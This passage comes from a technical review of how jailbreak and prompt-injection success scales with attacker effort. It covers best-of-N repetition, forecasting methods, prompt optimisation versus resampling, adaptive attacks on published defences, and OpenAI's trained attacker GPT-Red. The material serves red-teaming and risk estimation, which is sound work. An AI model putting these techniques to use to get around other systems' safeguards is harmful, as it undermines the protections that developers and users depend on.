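where a and b are constants for each model. When ASR@N is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of goals not yet reached. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 0.89 after 100 attempts, 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halved it, which gives a b of about 0.28.

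In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer and colleagues explain how exponential curves can average to a power law. Using the same attack data, they confirmed that the chance of failure on each goal falls exponentially with repeated tries. The average over all goals falls more slowly because a small fraction of them have extremely low success probabilities and take far more tries to reach.

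As an invented example, suppose half the goals have q = 0.1, a quarter have q = 0.01, an eighth have q = 0.001, and so on. The table shows the share of goals not yet reached in this mixture, in a set of equally hard goals with the same ASR@1 of 5.3%, and in two altered versions of the mixture. In the first altered version, the hardest quarter of the goals all have q = 0.001. In the second, a tenth of the goals are impossible and the rest follow the mixture.

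| Attempts per goal | Equally hard goals | Mixture | Mixture, no q below 0.001 | Mixture, 10% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 58% | 65% | 65% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 33% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 16% | 9% | 25% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 8% | 0.001% | 17% |

After N attempts, the attacker has reached nearly all the goals with q well above 1/N and hardly any with q well below it. Making ten times as many attempts reaches roughly one more group of goals. Since each group is half the size of the one before, the share of goals not yet reached halves each time, from 65% to 33%, 16% and 8%. The equally hard goals have the same ASR@1, but nearly all of them have been reached after 100 attempts, so ASR@1 alone can't distinguish the two cases.

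In general, b depends on how the goals' success probabilities are distributed near zero. If the density of q there is close to C × q^(b − 1), for some constant C, then for large N the share not yet reached is approximately

∫ C q^(b − 1) e^(−qN) dq = C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a number that depends only on b. A smaller b means that more of the goals are very hard, so progress is slower. With b = 1, which corresponds to a flat density near zero, ten times as many attempts would cut the remaining share to a tenth. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, success follows this power law only if the density has this shape near zero.

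Other results from Hughes and colleagues also suggest that goals differ in difficulty. They ranked the goals by the number of attempts each one took, and the rankings for different models mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. A goal that takes thousands of attempts on one model is therefore likely to be hard on another too, and the failed attempts are not just bad luck.

### Where the curve bends or flattens

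A power law can continue only if there are always harder goals left to reach, but every benchmark has a hardest goal. Once only that goal and a few like it remain, the share of goals not yet reached falls exponentially, as in the fourth column of the table. Schaeffer and colleagues give this as the reason Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law. The attack reached every goal within its budget, so the data had no tail of nearly impossible goals.

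The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes a crossover from power-law growth to exponential growth. Biroli thinks such crossovers can come from the size of the benchmark rather than a change in how the model behaves. He calculated curves for random subsets of his 400 requests. Each curve followed the general pattern until the subset's hardest request dominated it, which happened later for larger subsets.

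Biroli also disputes that the exponent is fixed before that point. In his data, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. He tracks the share of goals not yet reached, which starts near 1 and can only fall slowly at first, while Hughes and colleagues track −log ASR@N. Their GPT-4o figures between 100 and 10,000 attempts give a nearly constant exponent of 0.38 to 0.39 for −log ASR@N, while the exponent for the share not reached rises from 0.30 to 0.35. This difference between the measures is too small to account for an exponent above 2. However, Biroli also used smaller targets and set the noise level so that typical success rates were 1 to 5%, which leaves fewer very hard goals. A power law describes the 2024 results reasonably well over the range Hughes and colleagues tested, but there is no strong reason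 to expect the same exponent on another target or at much larger N.

Impossible goals make the curve level off, as in the last column of the table, where the remaining share can never fall below 10%. An impossible goal is hard to tell from a very hard one in practice. With a strict set of labels, up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests had no success in 10,000 attempts, but for any one of them this only puts q below about 0.03%. Grading can also produce an apparent plateau. The curve for Claude 3 Opus flattened because the program had stopped at responses that the automatic judge accepted and human reviewers later rejected. Those goals counted as failures even though the attack had attempts left.

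Against a deterministic target, the curve for a fixed prompt is flat after the first attempt, but varied prompts can still get different responses.

Rate limits and account bans affect attackers more than testers. A rate limit slows an attack without lowering its chance of success after a given number of attempts. At one attempt a minute, 10,000 attempts take about a week. A ban ends the attack early. After 50 attempts per goal, scrambling had succeeded on 34% of the goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the provider had closed accounts at that point, an attacker with one account and one goal would have had about a one-in-three chance of success, compared with the 78% that a tester measures after 10,000 attempts.

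### Replications in 2026

The basic result has held up on somewhat newer models. Feng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts with scrambled text at each of 159 HarmBench goals. They achieved 93% of the goals on GPT-4.1-mini and 98% on Llama-3.1-8B under one judge, and 89% and 88% under another. With 100 attempts per goal and no defence, Zhang and colleagues reached 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 62% on Gemma-2-9B. None of these is a frontier model of late 2026. Biroli says he did not test frontier models because of a lack of computing power and the providers' terms of service.

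The closest evidence on recent frontier models comes from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026). It includes roughly 50,000 attempts on each of the two Claude models using fixed methods of disguising a request's text, a family that includes scrambling. On Opus 4.8, 80 attempts (0.17%) succeeded, and on Fable 5, 17 (0.04%) did.

These per-attempt rates are not enough to predict how well repetition would work. If every goal on Fable 5 had a 0.04% chance of success per attempt, 10,000 attempts at each would succeed on about 98% of the goals. If all 17 successes came from two or three weak goals and the rest were impossible, 10,000 attempts at each would succeed only on those few. Success counts for each goal would distinguish these cases.

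## Forecasting risk beyond the tested number of attempts

Success counts for each goal show whether successes are concentrated in a few goals or spread thinly across many. A team can also use them to forecast what an attacker with a much larger budget would achieve. Simulating real use can't replace this forecast because, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), even OpenAI's simulation of deployment loses resolution once a behaviour is rare enough.

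Two published forecasts extend different parts of a test. Jones and colleagues test up to 1,000 queries and forecast the worst of up to 90,000. Feng and colleagues make 100 attempts at each goal with one attack and forecast how many goals the same attack would reach with 1,000 attempts at each.

### From 1,000 queries to 90,000

The worst of 90,000 queries lies near the level that one query in 90,000 exceeds. A test of 1,000 cannot show that level, so Jones and colleagues measure how fast the highest probabilities in the test rise and extend the trend. They first convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

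ψ = −log(−log p)

The score ψ is −2.6 for a probability p of one in a million, −2.2 for one in 10,000 and 0.4 for one half. It rises without limit as p approaches 1, so extending an upward trend in ψ never gives a probability above 1.

The shape of the trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. Let the survival function S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In the Gumbel case, its logarithm is roughly a straight line at high scores:

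log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test and ignore the rest. If one query in n scores above ψ_n, then S(ψ_n) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aψ_n + b

−log n = aψ_n + b

ψ_n = −(log n + b) / a

In their paper, the last line has log n − b, apparently a misprint. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign. The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

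With this formula, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It shrinks by another third for each further factor of ten, to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, which are probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. One response to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have shown nothing. (With the misprinted sign, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would be over 99%.)

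Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The targets were two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. In most of the experiments, the researchers counted only one particular sentence of dangerous information as a failure. They could calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, which avoided sampling millions of responses. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, an approach they call the log-normal method.

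The table gives average errors in factors of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line underestimated the risk in 34% of the worst-query forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates give developers false confidence. The line came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, but its average error was still 1.7, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a factor in the thousands. Its average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method barely improved.

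A smaller experiment came closer to real red teaming. Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any response that contained a key term for the substance. The line's forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. These errors are much smaller than in the larger experiment, partly because the probabilities were higher and the extrapolation was shorter.

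### Where the line goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the error of this forecast mathematically. Part of the error is noise from fitting only ten points. Even on a perfectly straight tail, the best possible estimate from the ten highest scores of how fast scores rise is typically off by about a third. In the example above, a rise one third slower or faster would change the forecast for one query in 100,000 from 1.7% to 0.5% or 4.4%.

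The noise also raises forecasts on average. The top score among 1,000 test queries tends to be more extreme than the one-in-1,000 level where the fit places it, which tilts the line towards higher risk. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated risk more often than they underestimated it.

The error also depends on the shape of the tail. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off. It can be far too low when the test includes no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. Suppose one query in 1,000 uses a technique that works far better than the others. A random test of 500 queries will miss that technique 61% of the time, and the line will then be fitted only to results from the weaker ones. A deployment with 50,000 queries would include about 50 that use the stronger technique.

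Real prompts can produce errors of this size. Schwarzer and Niekum used user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a response would open with an offensive word. They tested eleven open-weight models and fitted each line to a sample of 44 prompts. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true figure was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

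This was a harsh test, since 44 prompts is less than half of the smallest set that Jones and colleagues used, and the factors are for the worst deployment size for each model. The direction of the error can also change with the size of the test. Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar offensive-word measure on one small model and forecast risk for deployments ten times as large as the test. Their forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000, so a developer cannot correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin.

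### From 100 attempts per goal to 1,000

Feng and colleagues call their method SABER, for scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk. It keeps the attack and the type of goal the same and raises only the number of attempts. Let q be the chance that one attempt at a given goal succeeds. The method assumes that q varies between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to

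q^(α − 1) × (1 − q)^(β − 1)

A goal survives N attempts with probability (1 − q)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives an exact formula for the share of goals not reached:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α). The first does not depend on N, so call it C:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

This is the power law for repeated attacks again, with α as the exponent. A team that has already made n attempts per goal knows ASR@n, and 1 − ASR@n ≈ C × n^(−α). Dividing one equation by the other removes C:

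ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack reaches 60% of the goals in 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3. The share of goals not reached after 1,000 attempts is then 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 0.2, so the forecast is 80%. The forecast would be 68% with an α of 0.1 and 96% with an α of 1. A small α therefore means slow growth, although one remark in the paper incorrectly describes it as a sign that risk grows rapidly.

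Solving the formula for N gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen share of the goals, τ:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

If ASR is 60% after 100 attempts, reaching 95% would take about 102,000 attempts per goal if α is 0.3, but 3,200 if α is 0.6. A modest error in α can therefore put the budget forecast off by a factor of ten or more, even when the forecast of ASR@1000 is nearly right.

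Feng and colleagues estimate α and β by choosing the values that make the observed success counts most likely. This treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as hard but possibly achievable with more attempts. The naive method, which substitutes observed success rates for q in 1 − (1 − q)^N, gives every such goal zero probability of success at any N.

### How accurate SABER was

Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on two targets, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with two judges, for a total of 12 combinations. The attacks were random scrambling; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings to append to a request; and Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench goals to find the true success rates, then forecast ASR@1000 from random samples of 100 attempts per goal.

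SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. For the scrambling attack on GPT-4.1-mini, under one judge, SABER forecast a success rate of 89.4% and the naive method 77.2%, while the true rate was 92.6%. SABER's largest error was about six points, for the same attack and target under the other judge.

Some of these forecasts were easy because the true ASR@1000 was above 97% in half of the combinations, which left little room to overestimate it. In the other six, SABER's average error was 2.5 points and the naive method's was 17.3, so SABER's advantage was not limited to the easy cases. But all 12 forecasts extend to only ten times the tested number of attempts, and nine were slightly too low. Feng and colleagues also report that their errors tend to be underestimates.

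Using fewer goals made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. The average error was 1.7 points with all 159 goals, 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Feng and colleagues have released the method as a Python package that can calculate a confidence interval for each forecast. The interval they derive for the formula above accounts only for uncertainty in α, not for error in the measured ASR@n or the possibility that the Beta distribution is the wrong shape.

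The fitted parameters also explain why scrambling overtook ADV-LLM within 15 attempts on GPT-4.1-mini. Under one judge, α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for scrambling, so scrambling improved faster with repetition. The fitted curves start at success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for scrambling, but after 1,000 attempts ADV-LLM had reached 75% of the goals and scrambling 93%. A red team that ranked the two by ASR@1 would have missed that scrambling works better for a persistent attacker.

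Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had earlier used a Beta distribution to forecast both jailbreaks and successes on mathematics problems. The usual method at the time was to plot success against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. They note that the points on such a plot are not independent, because they come from the same attempts, and that a small test may end before the power law begins. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as the usual method's in every setting they tried.

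They also propose sending each new attempt to whichever goal currently looks hardest, since the easy goals have little effect on success at large N. On invented data with one very hard goal among many easy ones, this worked much better than giving every goal the same number of attempts. On real data, they could not easily separate the benefit of this rule from the benefit of the Beta fit.

### Goals that may never give way

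A Beta distribution gives every goal a q above zero, even if some goals are impossible, so the forecast ASR@N always approaches 100% as N grows. If 30% of the goals in the example above were impossible, the success rate could never pass 70%, and the forecast of 80% after 1,000 attempts would be at least ten points too high.

Results from very long runs vary widely between models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent each of 313 plain harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five open-weight models. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful response was 99.5% on Llama-3.2-1B, 74% on Llama-3.1-8B, 64% on Qwen2.5-7B, 27% on Phi-4 and 18% on Olmo-3-7B. With greedy decoding, fewer than 2% of the requests drew a harmful response on every model except the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B.

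Repetition alone raised the attack success rate to almost 100% on one model but left it below 20% on another. As in Biroli's tests, 10,000 failures do not prove that a request is impossible. But a request that works once in ten million tries is effectively impossible on any budget that a tester or attacker is likely to have, so a forecast of eventual success is of little use.

Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a third parameter, π, for the share of impossible goals. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π. But a short test provides almost no information about π, because it can't distinguish impossible goals from very hard ones.

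The forecast also relies on the assumed Beta shape for the moments of q beyond the hundredth, which affect ASR@1000 but can't be measured with 100 attempts per goal. In statistical checks, the Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. These checks mostly test the fit for goals with enough successes to measure, while the long-run forecast depends on goals with too few. Still, the forecasts for the two failed combinations were within 2.3 points of the truth. This suggests that a tenfold extrapolation tolerates a moderately wrong shape, but nobody has shown that a thousandfold one does.

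### New techniques and attackers who learn

Both forecasts assume that future attempts will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who do not adapt. In SABER, q stays fixed from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues make the same assumption and note that it excludes adaptive jailbreaking. If an attacker uses each refusal to write a better prompt, the chance of success rises as the attack goes on, and a forecast made from independent attempts will be too low.

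To measure the effect of new techniques, Schwarzer and Niekum told a small model to keep a password secret and attacked it with several families of prompts. When the test used only the mildest family and the deployment used the others, the mean squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by two standard measures of overall difference and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. A test set that closely resembles ordinary traffic may therefore give a poor forecast of the most dangerous prompts in that traffic.

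Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for unseen queries. They had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, then used a random 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case in the other 70%. Nearly every request would have had rewordings in both groups, so the experiment did not test forecasts for new requests or new techniques. The result supports forecasting across different phrasings of familiar requests, over a deployment little more than twice the size of the test.

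### What each forecast needs from the test

To forecast the worst query, a team mainly needs breadth, meaning hundreds or thousands of prompts with techniques in roughly the proportions it expects from attackers. Rewordings are worth including even though they do not count as distinct attacks. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings could change an elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. On Phi-4, the probability for one request rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording, so testing a single phrasing can be very misleading about a request's risk.

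Each prompt also needs some repeated tries, because the fit uses the prompt's elicitation probability, not just whether it ever succeeded. With 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the test takes 100,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this number by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to have among the highest probabilities. When fewer than ten prompts had any success in 100 responses, they drew 500 responses per prompt.

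With too few responses per prompt, chance variation can look like a tail of high-risk prompts. If 1,000 prompts all had an elicitation probability of 1%, the ten highest success rates from 100 responses each would mostly be 4% or 5% by chance. A line fitted through those ten points would forecast prompts with even higher rates in deployment, although every prompt has the same 1% probability. Sampling new responses to those ten prompts would reveal the error.

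A developer with access to the model's weights can measure small probabilities from fewer responses. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling: they draw responses from a version of the target altered to comply more often, then weight each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the real target to its probability under the altered one. The average estimates the real elicitation probability. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another method for measuring rare outputs and suggests using its estimates in the forecast of Jones and colleagues. Outside testers of a closed model usually have to draw the full number of responses that ordinary sampling requires.

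SABER needs a different mixture, with a single attack tried a moderate number of times on each of many goals. One attempt per goal is not enough because it only measures the average success rate, α / (α + β), which many pairs of α and β share. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

Real benchmarks seldom have that many goals. When Feng and colleagues had about 800 attempts for each combination of attack, target and judge, making ten attempts at each of 80 goals gave an average error of 3.0 points. This was slightly lower than the error from 20 attempts at each of 40 goals or five at each of 159. With about 8,000 attempts, the error was between 2.1 and 2.3 points however they divided the attempts. A team with a fixed benchmark can therefore try every goal and use any remaining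 attempts to repeat them.

The fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, target, judge and set of goals, so a team comparing attacks has to repeat the test for each one. Making 50 attempts at each of 159 goals takes 7,950 attempts per attack, so a budget of 80,000 attempts covers ten attacks. At ten attempts per goal, the same budget covers fifty attacks, with somewhat rougher forecasts for each. Fifty rough forecasts are probably more useful to a team that doesn't yet know which techniques work on its target, and the team can then make more attempts with the attacks whose forecasts rise fastest.

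## Improving a prompt or sampling it more often

Besides trying new attacks and repeating old ones, a team can use part of its budget to strengthen an attack by revising its prompt in steps until the target complies more often. Each step uses compute that could have generated more responses, so the team has to decide how long to improve a prompt before sampling it repeatedly.

### Improvement steps and responses in one budget

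Beyer and colleagues treat this as a problem of dividing a fixed amount of computing. An attack takes T steps, each with its own version of the prompt. At step t, the attacker draws n_t responses to the current version, which may be none, and then improves the prompt for the next step. The attack succeeds if a judge marks any response from any step as harmful. With a budget B, the attacker must keep to

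Σ_t (cost of improving the prompt at step t + cost of n_t responses) ≤ B

Most published attacks use nearly all their compute either to improve a prompt or to sample responses. GCG changes a string of tokens attached to the request over hundreds of steps, then samples a single response, which takes less than 0.01% of its compute. Best-of-N jailbreaking does not improve the prompt and samples one response to each scrambled version of the request. Hardly any of the attacks that Beyer and colleagues reviewed sampled several responses to the same prompt.

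They compared three schedules for dividing responses among an attack's prompts. Suppose an attack has 10 steps, each producing one prompt, and 20 responses in total. Optimise-then-sample draws all 20 from the final prompt. Uniform sampling draws two from each of the 10 prompts. Block sampling draws only from the last few prompts, for example four responses from each of the last five.

The experiment covered five attacks, 100 HarmBench goals and four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a Llama 3 8B with the Circuit Breakers defence, and a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, trained to return to refusing even after it has begun to comply. The researchers ran each attack in its usual form, saved the prompt from every step, and sampled many responses to each prompt at temperature 0.7. This let them work out the result of any schedule without rerunning the attack.

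The table shows how much compute one improvement step takes, measured in 256-token responses, and the success rates on Llama 3.1 8B. GCG and BEAST both search for a string to attach to the request. REINFORCE-GCG adds feedback from a judge to GCG. AutoDAN evolves handwritten templates, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request.

| Attack | Cost of one step | ASR@1 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
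| PAIR | 35 responses | 12% | 36% |
| BEAST | 45 responses | 21% | 52% |
| GCG | 92 responses | 32% | 65% |
| AutoDAN | 322 responses | 71% | 96% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 responses | 37% | 68% |

(The raw costs in the paper's appendix imply slightly different ratios, from about 26 to 420.)

At these rates, an attacker can sample many more responses by giving up very little improvement to the prompt. With GCG, a budget equivalent to 10,000 responses covers either 108 steps and 64 responses or 100 steps and 800 responses.

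### How many responses to draw

The attacks usually end with one greedy response. The plan that reached the same level of harm with the least computing used far fewer steps to improve the prompt and drew 100 to 200 responses. In some cases this cut the computing a hundredfold. At equal computing, drawing more responses raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. Higher levels of harm required still more sampling. For GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the best plans used close to 500 responses, the most that Beyer and colleagues tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

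These numbers are large because the prompts take a lot of compute to produce. A GCG run of 250 steps uses as much compute as generating 23,000 responses, and the square-root rule for compute-heavy attacks would give such a prompt about 150 tries if its two kinds of variation were equally large. Scrambled prompts take almost no compute to write, and Biroli calculates that an attacker should draw only a handful of responses to each. In his fitted model, the best number is about four if processing a new prompt takes as much compute as generating one response, and about nine if it takes four times as much.

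These figures include only the cost of computing. If a person has to read every response, each one might cost fifty times as much as the computing alone, and a GCG step would then cost less than two responses. A team that pays for human review should therefore improve its prompts for longer than the experiment suggests.

The schedule made little difference. Sampling twenty responses to the final prompt worked about as well as spreading twenty over the whole run, which suggests that the prompts hadn't improved much. Beyer and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 responses to the prompt from each step and comparing the success rate with that of the first prompt. Only GCG's prompts, and to a lesser extent PAIR's, improved consistently. AutoDAN's and BEAST's prompts each improved on only one of the four models, although AutoDAN's templates worked so well from the start on two of the others that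 there was little room to improve.

Much of the apparent progress of these attacks therefore comes from extra tries. PAIR, for example, draws a response at each of its 20 steps, so even an attacker model that learned nothing would have 20 chances to succeed. On Llama 3.1 8B, sending the plain request 50 times achieved 46% of the goals, more than sending PAIR's rewritten version 50 times. Comparisons of attacks can account for this by fixing the number of tries. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that take several turns of conversation, gives every attack the same number of turns, retries and calls to the target.

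When a prompt did improve, the target refused less often, but the answers it gave were no more harmful than before. This held even for REINFORCE-GCG, which rewards harmful content directly. Beyer and colleagues have no explanation for it.

The number of responses can also change which model looks safer. Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B had a lower ASR@1 than Llama 3.1 8B (25% against 32%) but a higher ASR@50 (73% against 65%). More goals seem to have a small chance of success against Gemma than against Llama. With only 100 goals, gaps of seven or eight points could be due to chance.

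Some of the extra successes may be mistakes by the judge, since each further response gives it another chance to make one. Two people checked 400 responses that the judge had marked as harmful. They agreed with 59% of the marks on single greedy responses, and with 54% when the response was the only success in its run. Correcting for such errors lowered GCG's ASR@50 on Llama 3.1 8B only from 65% to 62%. But the correction treats the judge's mistakes as independent, and a judge that mislabels one response to a request may well mislabel similar ones.

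### When improvement is worth its cost

On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling the plain request 1,000 times reached 65% of the goals, while sampling an optimised prompt 50 times reached 84%. The optimised prompts came from GCG with a new objective that makes the start of the target's response less predictable, so repeated samples vary more.

The comparison is less one-sided when it includes the compute used by the optimization steps. The table shows the same attack on all four models. Each step with the new objective is assumed to use as much compute as an ordinary GCG step, and the ranges cover temperatures of 0.7 and 1.

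| Target | 1,000 plain responses (cost 1,000) | 5 steps, then 50 responses (cost about 510) | 250 steps, then 50 responses (cost about 23,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 45–51% | 56% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61–71% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 9–13% | 3% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 9% | 5% | 55% |

On the two undefended models, five steps of improvement matched or beat 1,000 plain responses with half the compute. Continuing to 250 steps helped further but took 23 times as much compute as the plain responses. If plain sampling on Llama 3.1 8B kept following the power law implied by its results at 50 and 1,000 responses, 23,000 responses would reach about 79% of the goals, close to the 84% reached with 250 steps. On the deeply aligned model, the same extrapolation gives at most 20%, so the long optimisation was clearly worthwhile there. Against Circuit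 Breakers it wasted compute, and the usual GCG objective did little better, reaching 11%.

A team can't know in advance which of these cases it faces, but it can find out using little of its budget. Before starting a long optimisation, it can draw a few hundred responses to the plain request and to a lightly improved version.

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) also finds that sampling a stronger prompt works better than sampling a plain one. It gives both the same token budget, which allows fewer attempts with the stronger prompt because that prompt is longer. The stronger prompt still succeeded more often at every budget, and the benefit of strengthening the prompt grew with the budget.

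Beyer and colleagues worked mostly with models below 10 billion parameters, but two attacks they checked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results. They fixed their schedules in advance, and suggest that one could instead decide during an attack whether to use the budget for another step or another response.

### Search that adapts to a defence

Improving a prompt helps most when the attacker tailors it to a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reportedly kept attack success rates near zero. Some defend against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. For each defence, the team chose the type of adaptive search it expected to work best and tuned it to that defence. The attacks succeeded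 more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

For the prompt-injection defences, the team compared its automated search with a single fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. The search had up to 800 attempts at each scenario. These are the results for two of the models and three of the defences:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
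|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A tester who ran only the fixed attack would conclude that MELON makes Gemini 2.5 Pro safe and that GPT-5 Mini needs no defence. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with any of the seven defences or with no defence, while the search succeeded in 47 to 81% of scenarios.

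When the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. The search mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that several parallel searches would use the rest of the budget better than one long search.

They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search tried, the search succeeded in 69%, while each scenario had at least one participant who succeeded. But hundreds of people may have tried each scenario, whereas the search had only one run, and its results varied a lot between runs. If each new run had an independent 69% chance in every scenario, three runs would succeed in 97% of them. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others.

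Comparing the search with individual participants is fairer. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the participants' advantage came largely from having many people with different ideas, which supports breadth even when every attacker adapts.

### GPT-Red, a trained attacker

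By July 2026, OpenAI had a far stronger automated attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection, while those models were trained to resist it. The training used about as much compute as the final training stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

One experiment tested whether learning from failures helps an attacker. An ordinary language model without safety training made a number of attempts to get a GPT-5 model to break its developer's instructions. In one condition the attempts were independent, and in the other the attacker saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Seeing earlier results gave a higher success rate for the same number of attempts, and the gap widened as the number of attempts grew.

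A difference in attackers may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that most improvement methods barely improve a prompt. In the experiments of Beyer and colleagues, PAIR's attacker was Vicuna 13B, a small model from 2023. OpenAI's attacker was probably far more capable, and it could also see much more of what the target did in response. The benefit of spending a budget on adaptive search therefore depends on the attacker, and older results are likely to understate that benefit.

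OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of this gap comes from being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write one attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test attacks on the target first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

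OpenAI's 13% is compatible with the 100% that Nasr and colleagues report for humans. OpenAI averaged over human attacks, while Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a success if anyone succeeded.

### What fixed attack sets still measure

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then resisted every attack in the fixed set that people had written for the 2025 competition. When tested with strong attacks, task sets and a whole field of work that OpenAI had kept out of its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Some of the remaining failures may be labelling errors, but a team that tested only with the human-written set would still have missed many real ones.

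Fixed sets of attacks lose value partly because developers train on similar attacks. A set collected from one model can also miss the weaknesses of another. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks often failed because the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

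A fixed set of prompts is still useful for checking whether an old weakness has come back, and a team can schedule its attempts so that this uses little of its budget. The prompts also don't change in response to the results, so each one has a definite elicitation probability that the team can compare across versions of a model.

### What a search can and cannot estimate

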